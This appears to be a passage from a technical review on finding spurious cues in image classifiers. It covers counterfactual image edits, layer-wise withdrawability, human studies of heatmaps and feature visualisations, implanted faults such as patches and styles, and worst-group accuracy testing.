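Here f(x) is the label the classifier gives image x, c is the cue, and j is the class associated with the cue in the training data. To estimate the score, a team takes images that lack the cue and that the classifier does not already assign to j, adds the cue, and calculates the share that the classifier then assigns to j.

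The researchers had trained networks on images in which one class carried a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They used the score to check that a network had learned the cue before testing whether explanations revealed it. They counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for any of the cues, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

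These thresholds pick out clear cases for an experiment and are not release standards. A network with a score of 0.4 would count as neither faulty nor normal, and one with a score of 0.08 would count as normal although the cue moves 8 in every 100 images to the wrong class. Whether a team can accept that depends on how often the cue appears after deployment and how much the errors matter.

Adebayo and colleagues also had an advantage that most teams lack, because they could test with the same tag they had used in training. A classifier has seen many different arms, so a low score for an arm cut out of one photograph may just mean that the arm was a poor example.

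Here is how the test might go for the dumbbell, with invented numbers. A team takes 500 photographs of other classes, none of which the classifier labels "dumbbell", and pastes an arm into each. The classifier now labels 140 of them "dumbbell", which gives a spurious score of 140/500, or 0.28. But the patch also hides part of the scene and adds a sharp edge, and either of these could cause errors. The team therefore cuts a piece of tree bark to the same outline and pastes it into the same place in the same photographs. This time 15 switch to "dumbbell". The effect of the arm itself is then about

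(140 − 15) / 500 = 0.25

Only label changes to "dumbbell" count as evidence about the suspected cue. Many other photographs may change label because the patch covers the object, as when a photograph of a cat is relabelled "pillow".

With small differences, the team also has to consider chance. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for spurious cues in text classifiers, uses a two-proportion z-test for a similar comparison:

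z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples, and p is the rate in both sets combined. The arm and the bark give z = 10.9, which chance can't plausibly explain. If the arm had caused 20 switches instead of 140, z would be only 0.9. Since both patches went into the same photographs, a test that compares them photograph by photograph would be more suitable.

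*UNMASK* applies its test to real training examples before any are edited. It takes texts that contain the cue but belong to another class, and checks whether the classifier gives them the cue's label more often than it does texts without the cue. The equivalent for images would be to collect photographs of bare arms with no dumbbell. These have no pasted edges, but many may also show a gym, and the team couldn't tell whether the classifier was responding to the arm or the gym.

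The choice of control also affects what the team can conclude. Pasting in bark controls for the effect of pasting itself. A leg of the same size would show whether any bare skin has the same effect as the arm, and an arm in a sleeve would show whether the outline alone does.

### Removing the cue from images of the class

For removal, the usual measure is the drop in the class's logit. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write it as

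Δ = z_c(x) − z_c(x without q)

where z_c is the logit of the class c that the classifier predicted for the original image, and q is the cue. A positive value means that the cue supported the prediction.

The logit is more informative than the label. In an invented example, the dumbbell logit is 9 with the arm and 6.5 without it, while the logit of the runner-up, "barbell", stays at 6. The label remains "dumbbell", but removing the arm cuts the margin from 3 to 0.5. Wang and Lu count a cue as relevant if the logit drops by at least 0.5. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.5 divides the odds of the class against any other by about 1.65.

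Removing a suspected cue needs a control too, such as removing an equally large region elsewhere in the photograph. A drop in the logit doesn't show that the cue is spurious, because removing the bar from a dumbbell should also lower the logit. A person still has to judge whether the removed part belongs to the object.

### Ways of editing and what each leaves behind

The simplest way to add a cue is to cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) does this using the outlines that annotators have drawn around objects in public datasets, and it keeps each object in the same position in the new photograph. The pasted object has the lighting and scale of its old scene, and it may float in mid-air. A classifier might therefore ignore a pasted arm but still rely on arms in ordinary photographs.

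To remove an object, the same work either fills the box around it with grey or inpaints the area inside its exact outline, using a program to match the surroundings. It avoids boxes that include the main object, since the grey would cover both. This seriously limits the use of boxes for dumbbells, because a box around the arm will usually contain the hand and part of the bar. A grey box also introduces the missingness bias that Kang and colleagues avoid by deleting patches.

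Inpainting looks more natural, but only when enough of the scene remains visible. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that one inpainter removed objects convincingly when the background was visible. When only the object was visible, it filled the background around birds with feathers and beaks. Inpainting is therefore better suited to removing a small cue beside the object than to replacing a background that covers most of the frame.

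Image-editing models that follow written instructions have a related weakness. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that they rely on correlations in their own training data, so even a minor edit can change other parts of the image. For example, a model instructed to remove an arm might also remove the gym.

Inpainting can also change pixels far from the edit. Many inpainters compress the whole picture with an autoencoder and rebuild it, which leaves faint traces everywhere. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested how these traces and the new content each affect programs that detect AI-generated images. The detectors flagged 89% of inpainted photographs as fake. They still flagged 88% when the real object was put back into the rebuilt background, but only 11% when the original background was restored around the new content.

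Those programs are designed to detect such traces, and an ordinary classifier may be less sensitive to them. Still, Stojnić and colleagues showed that classifiers can learn from compression traces. A team can reduce the risk by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the edit. It can also pass some unedited photographs through the autoencoder and see whether the predictions change.

Wang and Lu checked their edited images before they looked at results. For images they could separate into layers, they required the pixels outside the edit to differ on average by no more than 1/255 of the brightness range. The object also had to be almost unchanged as measured by a separate network. They inspected 100 image pairs by eye for each dataset and editing method, and revised the procedure if more than 5% had a fault, such as a halo around the object or a cue that was still visible.

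### Generated counterfactual images

A person chooses the cue in the tests above, but a program can instead search for a small, realistic change to the photograph that makes the classifier give a different answer. The resulting counterfactual image can reveal a cue that nobody had suspected. Delzer and Bender want each counterfactual to change only one concept, so that people can interpret it, and want several per photograph, so that together they cover everything the classifier relies on.

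A person then judges what has changed. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, call a counterfactual true if it alters the feature that defines the class and false if it alters only something else. One of their datasets shows faces with a copyright tag that is more visible when the person smiles. An edit that changes the classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by altering the mouth is a true counterfactual, while one that does so by altering only the tag is false and reveals a fault. The researchers point out that heatmaps can't mark the absence of a feature and can miss sensitivity to size, position or colour, all of which an edited image can show.

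Neuhaus and colleagues used a generator to add cues such as graffiti and water jets to photographs, and this changed the predictions of their adversarially trained network. *DocVCE* (2025) generated counterfactuals for a classifier that sorts scanned documents by type, and in some cases adding or deleting an identification number changed the predicted type. Earlier work had found the same cue with heatmaps, a quite different method.

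Some generators are unsuitable for this purpose. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) penalises changes to features it treats as spurious. This may make explanations easier to accept, but it suppresses the false counterfactuals an inspector is looking for.

#### A test with a known amount of bias

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested whether counterfactuals change with the strength of a fault. The cue was the direction the X-ray was taken from. Patients with a lot of fluid around the lungs are less mobile, so hospitals more often X-ray them lying down, from the front. A classifier can learn to rely on this view instead of the fluid.

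The researchers simulated ten levels of this bias, with one classifier for each, and used their generator, RadCF, to change the view in test images. The diagnosis changed in 11% of cases with no bias and in 47% at the strongest bias. AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten classifiers, so it was a poor indicator of the bias.

Like the bark patch, the 11% is a baseline for how much change to expect without the fault. The generator may cause part of that change. In a separate check, another classifier found the original fluid status in only 72.6% of the images after RadCF had changed the view, although that classifier makes mistakes too. A team that tests a single classifier and gets a rate of 20% would need a similar baseline to know whether to worry.

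RadCF can also remove support devices from X-rays, which is the edit a team would want for the chest-drain problem. About 73% of these edits were successful according to a device classifier. If the team kept the failed edits, it could wrongly conclude that its own classifier ignores the drain. The measured success rate also depends on which classifier is used to check the edits. For the same images in which RadCF had tried to add or remove fluid, the rate ranged from 32% to 47% across six classifiers.

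#### Searching thousands of features

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals to search for cues. Its system, DiDAE, represents each photograph with CLIP and describes the result using the 6,144 features of a public sparse autoencoder. It approximates the classifier with a weighted sum of these features, which leaves a short list of candidates. It then sets one candidate (or a pair) to the highest or lowest value seen in real images and generates the resulting picture. The edit counts only if the real classifier's prediction changes and the feature has moved as intended in the new picture.

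This last check can remove most of the predicted changes. In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, the researchers chose the training photographs so that water jets appeared with fireboats. The approximation predicted 444 changed answers for the water jet and 309 for a feature automatically labelled "hertfordshire". After the check, 92 remained for the water jet and 4 for the other feature.

The system reported two cues for a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs to separate freight cars from passenger cars. One was graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found, and the other was rail tracks, which was new. The evidence for tracks is weaker than it looks. The edits often redrew the whole scene, and some left only an empty track. The classifier labelled these images "freight car", but it had to pick one of its two labels even when neither applied. On real photographs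 with tracks, it misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars.

Bender and colleagues also warn that the usual quality scores for counterfactuals can't distinguish a meaningful edit from an adversarial pattern that fools several networks, so someone still has to look at the images.

### Following a cue through the layers

Changing the image shows whether a cue matters, but not where in the network a team could remove its influence. Wang and Lu studied this by making the change inside the network:

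1. Run the classifier on a photograph with the cue and on a matched copy without it, and store the activations after each layer.
2. At one layer of the original run, overwrite the activations at the cue's position with those from the copy.
3. Let the network continue from there and record the class's logit.
4. Repeat for every other layer, each time starting from the unmodified original run.

They call the resulting measure withdrawability:

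W = (original logit − logit after the replacement) / (original logit − logit without the cue)

Suppose the logit is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If replacing activations at an early layer gives 5.3, W is 0.9 and nearly all of the cue's influence is gone. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 7.7, W is 0.1 and nearly all of the influence remains. The researchers call a cue locked in once W stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive tested layers.

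The tests used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on two sets of composite pictures. One set shows birds on land or water, and the other shows cars with a background and a second object that both usually match the type of car. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, the cue became locked in, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In most pairs, the difference between the two runs had begun to spread beyond the cue's position before W collapsed.

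Some loss of control is inevitable because a network has to combine information from the whole image to classify it. The vision transformer computes its class scores from a separate token that the method never replaces, so W must be zero by the last layer. The informative result is how early W collapses. For backgrounds, the matched copy also shows the opposite kind of scene, such as water in place of land, so the drop in the logit reflects both the loss of one cue and the addition of another.

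Repairs work better before lock-in. Wang and Lu trained a small network to reconstruct what the activations at the cue's position would have been without the cue. The best layer for this correction came before lock-in for 83% to 91% of images, and corrections before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than corrections after it. Their full method, which picks a layer for each image, reached 93.8% on the birds, compared with 91.4% for the best fixed layer and 75.8% for the uncorrected classifier. The method needs someone to outline the cue in every image, even after release, which would be impractical for arms that can appear anywhere.

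A team that blanks out the arm's position in one of the last layers should therefore expect much of the arm's influence to remain. Other late corrections can work. In the same comparison, retraining only the final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy on the birds to 89.8%, probably because the new weights reduce the cue's effect wherever its traces have spread. SpuFix, which subtracts a cue's contribution from the logit, also works regardless of position. After either repair, the team can again add and remove the cue in real images to see how far the spurious score and the logit drop have fallen.

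## How often people find the fault: controlled experiments

Editing an image can confirm that a classifier relies on arms, but only if someone already suspects this. Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary classifier's faults, so it is hard to measure how often visualisations help people find them. Researchers therefore deliberately train a fault into a network, show people visualisations of the network and count how many notice the fault.

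### Huskies, wolves and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight were right. The other two were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the photographs with explanations from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's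 behaviour around one image to show which regions mattered most.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the students only judged a bad classifier. The explanations may have helped them recognise a fault or just made them more suspicious, and telling which would require a comparison with a sound classifier. The experiment also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The fault was also easy to find. Snow is visible and fills much of the frame, both errors suggested that the classifier relied on it, and 12 students had thought of it before they saw any explanation.

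A second experiment in the same paper did include a better classifier, though it classified text rather than images. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on newsgroup posts and another on the same posts with many of the misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on newly collected websites (57.3% against 69.0%). People who saw explanations from both side by side were good at picking the one that did better on the websites. That is encouraging for a team choosing between two candidates, though this is probably easier than judging a single classifier alone.

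### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge both sound and faulty image classifiers. They first checked whether heatmaps reveal a known fault. They placed every bird in a training set against sky and every dog against bamboo forest, then trained a small network on these images. The network could distinguish empty sky from empty bamboo forest with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds.

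Most of the 15 heatmap methods that the researchers tested marked the background. The researchers compared each method's heatmaps with an ideal map that marks only the background, using the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, but high scores were easier to get on that one because the researchers had weighted it by the method's own heatmap of the bare background.

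In the study with people, 54 participants played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

| Heatmap | Sound network | Network relying on the background | Network trained on wrong labels |
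|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Most people who saw the background fault said the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Some of them recommended the classifier anyway. With integrated gradients, the median recommendation was the same as for the sound network.

Participants rejected networks with other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Checking labels can miss a network that relies on the background, because it gets the label right whenever the background fits. Adebayo and colleagues add that participants may have relied on the labels because they knew something about dogs. It's unclear what people would do with images they can't judge for themselves, such as X-rays.

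### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In later experiments, published in 2022, Adebayo and colleagues addressed the case where the inspector doesn't know what to look for. They compared normal networks with faulty ones that had learned to rely on a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. The networks estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds.

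They again compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, reading 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Three of their measures matter most here:

- **Detection** compares the faulty network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **False alarm** compares the normal network's map of the same image with that ideal map. A high value is bad, because the map points to a cue that the network ignores.
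- **Cause for concern** compares the faulty and normal networks' maps of an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because an inspector who looks only at such images would see little difference.

For the hand X-rays, the values were:

| Method | Detection (tag) | False alarm (tag) | Cause for concern (tag) | Detection (blur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
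| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Detection values for the tag were fairly high, but so were the false alarm values. For dog breeds, the gradient method scored 0.71 on detection and 0.76 on false alarm, so the network that ignored the tag produced the map that looked more like a pure tag detector's. An inspector would therefore have learned very little from seeing a bright tag. Guided backpropagation had the highest detection values but also the most false alarms, perhaps because it tends to trace outlines and a tag has sharp ones. None of the methods could show the blur, for which detection values never exceeded 0.35 on any task.

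The values for cause for concern are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag, but the maps of faulty and normal networks did differ. For three of the four methods, their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 across the tasks, which is weak on the paper's own scale. Maps from two normal networks that started from different random weights would differ too, and without knowing by how much, one can't attribute the difference to the fault. An inspector also normally has only one network, with no normal version to compare it with.

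The researchers also tested two explanations that are not heatmaps. One was concept testing with a method called TCAV, which, like TextCAVs, measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept. For TCAV, someone first has to collect images that show the concept, such as a hospital tag. TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the faulty network's scores looked like the normal network's.

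The other explanation ranks training images by how much each one influences the result for a given test image. If the test image had a tag, more of the faulty network's top-ranked training images had one too. But the inspector would have to pick a test image with a tag and then notice what the training images had in common.

#### What 200 people decided

To see how these explanations work in practice, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. Everyone rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in the earlier study, and some saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

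| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the three explanations gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The explanations had a statistically significant effect, but 3 is the middle of the scale, which means that people were unsure. A team that is unsure may well release the classifier.

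The other measurements suggest why people didn't go further. They have little to notice in an image without the cue. If they see a bright tag or stripe, they have to decide that it has nothing to do with dogs, and then that the fault lies in the network rather than the heatmap. A list of concept scores can't help them unless someone included the cue in it.

Among people who had received a warning, only those with concept scores gave the faulty network a median rating below 3. This is probably because they could look up the score for the cue they suspected. Someone with a heatmap has to judge how bright a tag must be before it counts, and the normal network's heatmap may highlight the tag too. Concept testing also produced fewer false alarms in the researchers' measurements.

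I'd be wary of making much of the gap between the two methods, though.

Warned participants rated the faulty network one point below the normal one, whether they saw heatmaps or concept scores. The faulty network's rating fell below the midpoint with concept scores because that group also rated the normal network lower than the heatmap group did. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty network higher than the normal one, 4 to 3, which gives some idea of how noisy the medians are.

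### Whether the explanations contain the information

People might miss a fault because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because they can't see the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish these two causes in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. The subtitle, "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations", is a direct reply to the title of the 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues.

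They replaced the human inspector with a second classifier, which reads an explanation and predicts whether it came from a faulty network. For each cue they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple pictures of shapes. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the other 30 of each kind. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On one of the two sets of shapes, the results were:

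| Cue | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 72% | 80% | 74% |

Heatmaps contained useful information even when the cue was missing. For pictures of the affected class without the cue, the second classifier was right 84% to 90% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about a fault, but in a form that people often can't perceive.

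They also criticise the similarity measures. In a toy test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on detection, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps, while the second classifier's accuracy fell from 82% to 51%. The 0.965 probably depends on how the researchers scaled the maps, since Adebayo and colleagues got a similarity close to zero for two images of random noise. The score can't be fully trusted if it depends so much on such choices.

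The two papers are compatible, because one is mainly about what people notice and the other about what a trained program can extract. The reply is also less relevant to unknown cues than its title suggests, because the second classifier was trained on 70 networks with the same cue it had to detect, and a team that could train those networks would already know the cue. It would be more useful to know whether a classifier trained on tags and stripes would also recognise a network that relies on arms.

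#### Comparing with a set of normal networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, assumed less about the fault. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting point, and gathered 24 unusual ones. For each visualisation they calculated

A = (average distance to the normal networks' visualisations) / (average distance between the normal networks' visualisations)

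The denominator provides a baseline, which the cause-for-concern values lack. The researchers counted a network as detected if its average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every normal network. They tested four kinds of heatmap and also caricatures, which are images generated to activate a layer the same way a given photograph does.

All five methods detected the networks with the most drastic changes, such as those trained on very noisy images. These networks also had lower accuracy on an ordinary test, so a team would hardly need a visualisation to spot them. The methods did much worse on faults that leave accuracy almost unchanged. None detected a network trained without images of one of the classes, or one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

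No method was best at detecting every kind of fault. For four of the networks, between 10% and 100% of the training images had a spurious cue, the number of the correct class printed in the corner. Integrated gradients detected the cue in all four networks, guided backpropagation in two, and Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM and caricatures in one each. But of the six networks with a hidden trigger, integrated gradients detected only one, while caricatures detected all six.

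Denain and Steinhardt also checked whether the scores were higher for images that contained the cue. For integrated gradients, the AUC was 0.77 to 0.85 in three of the networks, but only 0.42 in the network that had seen the number in every training image. Grad-CAM's AUC was 0.53 to 0.55, close to chance.

The researchers deliberately made the tests easy, so that a failure would be stronger evidence than a success. Real networks differ in design and training settings as well as in their starting point, which would make a fault harder to pick out. No people took part. A network counted as detected if its pictures differed measurably from normal, and a person might not see that difference.

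### Twelve implanted faults

The largest of these studies with people used generated images. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, implanted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. There were four of each type:

- **Patches.** A small picture pasted into a photograph changes the label. A smiley face, for example, produces "bullfrog".
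- **Styles.** Redrawing the whole photograph in a certain texture changes the label. Elephant skin produces "ice cream".
- **Natural objects.** An ordinary object in the scene changes the label. A fork produces "cicada".

To implant a patch or style, the researchers altered and relabelled about 1 in 3,000 training images. For a natural object, they relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images without altering them. The patches and styles then caused the intended misclassification in 82% to 100% of test images, and the natural objects did so in 31% to 43%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

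#### Heatmaps against an edge detector

The researchers tested 16 heatmap methods on photographs that already contained a patch, an advantage an inspector wouldn't have. They measured how well each map matched the patch's position in 100 photographs, for two networks. Only occlusion, which hides one part of the image at a time, consistently beat a simple edge detector. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

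This seems to conflict with the results of Denain and Steinhardt, whose heatmaps separated images with a hidden trigger from images without one almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.94. But a heatmap can change when a trigger appears without pointing at the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt could detect the change because they had 12 normal networks to compare with, whereas someone with a single heatmap needs it to point at the trigger.

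#### Generated images and 1,000 participants

For the main test, Casper and colleagues used nine methods that generate or search for images without needing photographs that contain the cue. They divided 1,000 people into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each fault, participants used the images to pick the cue from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

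No single method led to the right answer more than half the time. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, give the best result of the 2023 study as 49%. Some of those answers were lucky guesses. If a share k of participants recognised the cue and the rest guessed at random, then

k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49

which gives k = 0.42. The average also hides a large difference between types of fault, because no method helped people find the styles. If participants were only guessing on the four styles, an average of 49% means they were right about 67% of the time on the other eight faults.

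Images made for a class score were more useful than images made for inner units. The researchers had chosen the ten units in the penultimate layer that raised the affected class's score most. They suggest that these worked less well because the network probably recognises a cue through a combination of units, and because many of the chosen units respond to things unrelated to the cue. The class score therefore seems a better starting point for a team that suspects a particular class, although it can still miss a lot.

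The method used to make the image also mattered. Images made with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues were among the least helpful. One of the better methods adjusts an image generator until it produces a patch that changes the network's label when pasted into many photographs. Another, called SNAFUE, uses such patches to search about 265,000 real image patches for ones that activate the network similarly. Unlike ordinary feature visualisation, both methods search for features that cause errors when they appear in photographs of other things, which is close to what an inspector wants to know.

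The group that saw images from all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Different methods succeeded on different faults in ways that were hard to predict, so it makes sense to use several.

#### The 2024 competition

The competition asked entrants to beat the 49%. Yun and colleagues did, setting a new record with an improved version of the patch generator. Together, the methods in the study and the competition have now helped people find all the patches and natural objects, but none of the styles.

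Entrants also had to identify four secret faults without a list to choose from. The cues were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Across five entries, 15 of the 20 guesses were right. Two entries, Yun and colleagues' generator and TextCAVs, got all four right.

These are the best results in any of the experiments, and they come from specialists working freely rather than crowd workers answering a survey. But the organisers disclosed which class each cue affected and kept only the cue secret. Both winning methods also compared the faulty network with one that had no implanted faults. TextCAVs, for example, looked for words to which only the faulty network was sensitive. A team inspecting its own classifier has no fault-free version to compare it with, because whatever caused the fault was in the training data from the start.

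### Generated images or ordinary photographs

Participants in these studies never saw real photographs that strongly activate the same unit, which are the simplest alternative to a generated image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared generated images with such photographs. Its participants looked at reference images for one channel of the network InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would activate that channel more.

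Participants were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with real photographs, compared with 50% by chance. They were faster and more confident with the photographs. When they saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for a generated image and 73% for a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers had picked the channels at random or for being easy to interpret.

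These percentages are close to the best that people could do, because Borowski and colleagues chose the two new photographs from those that activated the channel most and least. More importantly, people can predict an activation without finding a fault. Suppose that a channel responds to arms and nearly every photograph of an arm in the collection also contains a dumbbell. Someone who thinks the channel detects dumbbells will still usually choose the right photograph. The experiment therefore can't test Olah and colleagues' argument that generated images separate what causes an activation from what accompanies that cause. It does show that a team should look at real photographs as well, which takes almost no extra work.

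Newer networks don't seem to make this easier. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues ran similar experiments on networks that differed in size, training data, design and training method. None of these differences made single units easier for people to interpret.

### When a program does the inspecting

Studies with people are expensive, so Casper and colleagues also gave their survey questions to CLIP, which did worse and was less consistent than the participants. In a separate trial, one model captioned sets of image patches that had fooled a classifier, and ChatGPT summarised what the captions had in common. ChatGPT correctly named cats and children, but for a set of red cars it missed the important feature, the colour. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models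 can do. Later interpretability agents can also run their own experiments, which neither trial allowed.

Other researchers have looked for faults without using pictures that a person has to interpret. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, to detect hidden triggers in finished networks. Some teams looked for statistical anomalies in the weights, which was fast but worked much less well on large networks. Others used trigger inversion, which works backwards from the network's behaviour to an input that would set off the fault. Trigger inversion required more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. It resembles the patch generators that worked best in the 2023 study, except that a program makes the final judgement.

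### How implanted faults differ from natural ones

Reese and colleagues found that networks often develop such weaknesses without any attacker, for instance by linking cows with grassy backgrounds. They call these "natural" trojans and report that attackers could exploit them like deliberate ones. Some of the methods built for implanted faults can therefore help with training mishaps too, though their success rates may not carry over.

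An implanted fault is easier to find than a real one in several ways. Casper and colleagues point out that implanting tends to create an unusually strong link between cue and label, which may make finding the fault much easier than real debugging. The implanted link can also look absurd. A fork in an image generated for "cicada" is plainly out of place, whereas an arm holding a dumbbell looks normal, so an inspector may not recognise it as a fault. Participants in the 2023 study also knew that every question had an answer and that it was one of eight, but someone inspecting a real classifier doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

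Other differences should make real faults easier to find than implanted ones. The implanted cues appeared in very few training images, and competition entrants Tagade and Rumbelow found that generated images tended to show the class's ordinary features instead. A natural cue that appears in most photographs of a class, as arms may with dumbbells, should be more prominent. Crowd workers also had only a set of pictures, while a team can spend days on a suspicious class and test its ideas by editing images.

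Searches for natural faults do find some. Earlier researchers, including Carter and colleagues, had fooled an ImageNet classifier on nine pairs of classes by pasting in pictures. When Casper and colleagues applied SNAFUE to an ordinary network, it found working patches for all nine pairs. It also revealed that a child in the picture could make the network label a tandem bicycle "tricycle", which the researchers attribute to bias in the training data. But without a list of the faults the search missed, nobody can calculate a success rate to compare with the 49%.

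On balance, the experiments probably overstate how often people would find an unsuspected natural cue by inspection. The reasons to think they understate it apply mostly to visible objects that appear throughout a class, such as the arm, and hardly apply to blur or a change of texture, which people failed to find even when researchers had made the fault as strong as they could.

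## What held-out testing finds and what it misses

Inspection works only if somebody notices an odd detail, and in the experiments with implanted faults people often didn't. A test avoids this problem. It compares the classifier's answers with the correct labels, so a fault that causes errors on the test images lowers the score whether or not anyone has thought of it. The difficulty is getting images on which the fault causes errors. Teams can choose from four main kinds of test, which usually rise in cost in this order:

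- **A random held-out split** uses photographs and labels that the team already has.
- **Accuracy by group** uses the same photographs, but someone has to record which of them contain the suspected cue.
- **Images from another source**, such as a different hospital or camera, require the team to collect and label new data.
- **Images built to break a cue** require someone to edit, generate or search for pictures in which the cue no longer goes with the class.

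A shifted test can use images from another source or images made to break the link between a cue and a class. In either case, that link may differ from the one in the training photographs.

### Accuracy by group

A random split hides a fault mainly because the score averages over images with and without the cue. The obvious remedy is to calculate accuracy separately for each combination of class and cue. A dumbbell detector has four such groups: dumbbells with an arm, dumbbells without one, other things with an arm, and other things without one. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four figures:

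worst-group accuracy = min over y, c of P( f(x) = y, given that x has label y and cue value c )

The invented classifier from the first section got 94.1% of dumbbells right overall, but only 20% of those without an arm. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore at most 20%, and lower if it does worse on bare arms.

The result depends on which attributes the team labels. Waterbirds, the public test set of birds pasted onto land or water, has background labels, so most researchers report accuracy by background. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, found that their classifier still correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water. They traced one cluster of the errors to size. The classifier wrongly predicted that these land birds were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. A team that had split its results only by background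 would have seen the errors but probably attributed them all to the water.

#### How many images a group needs

To estimate a group's accuracy to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a team needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

images, where p is the true accuracy. In the least favourable case, p = 0.5, this gives 385. If the group makes up 5% of the data, a random sample has to hold 385 / 0.05 = 7,700 images to include that many on average, and someone has to check all 7,700 for the cue. It gets much worse if the 5% refers to one class out of 1,000 equally common ones. A random sample would then need 7.7 million photographs to include 385 dumbbells without an arm.

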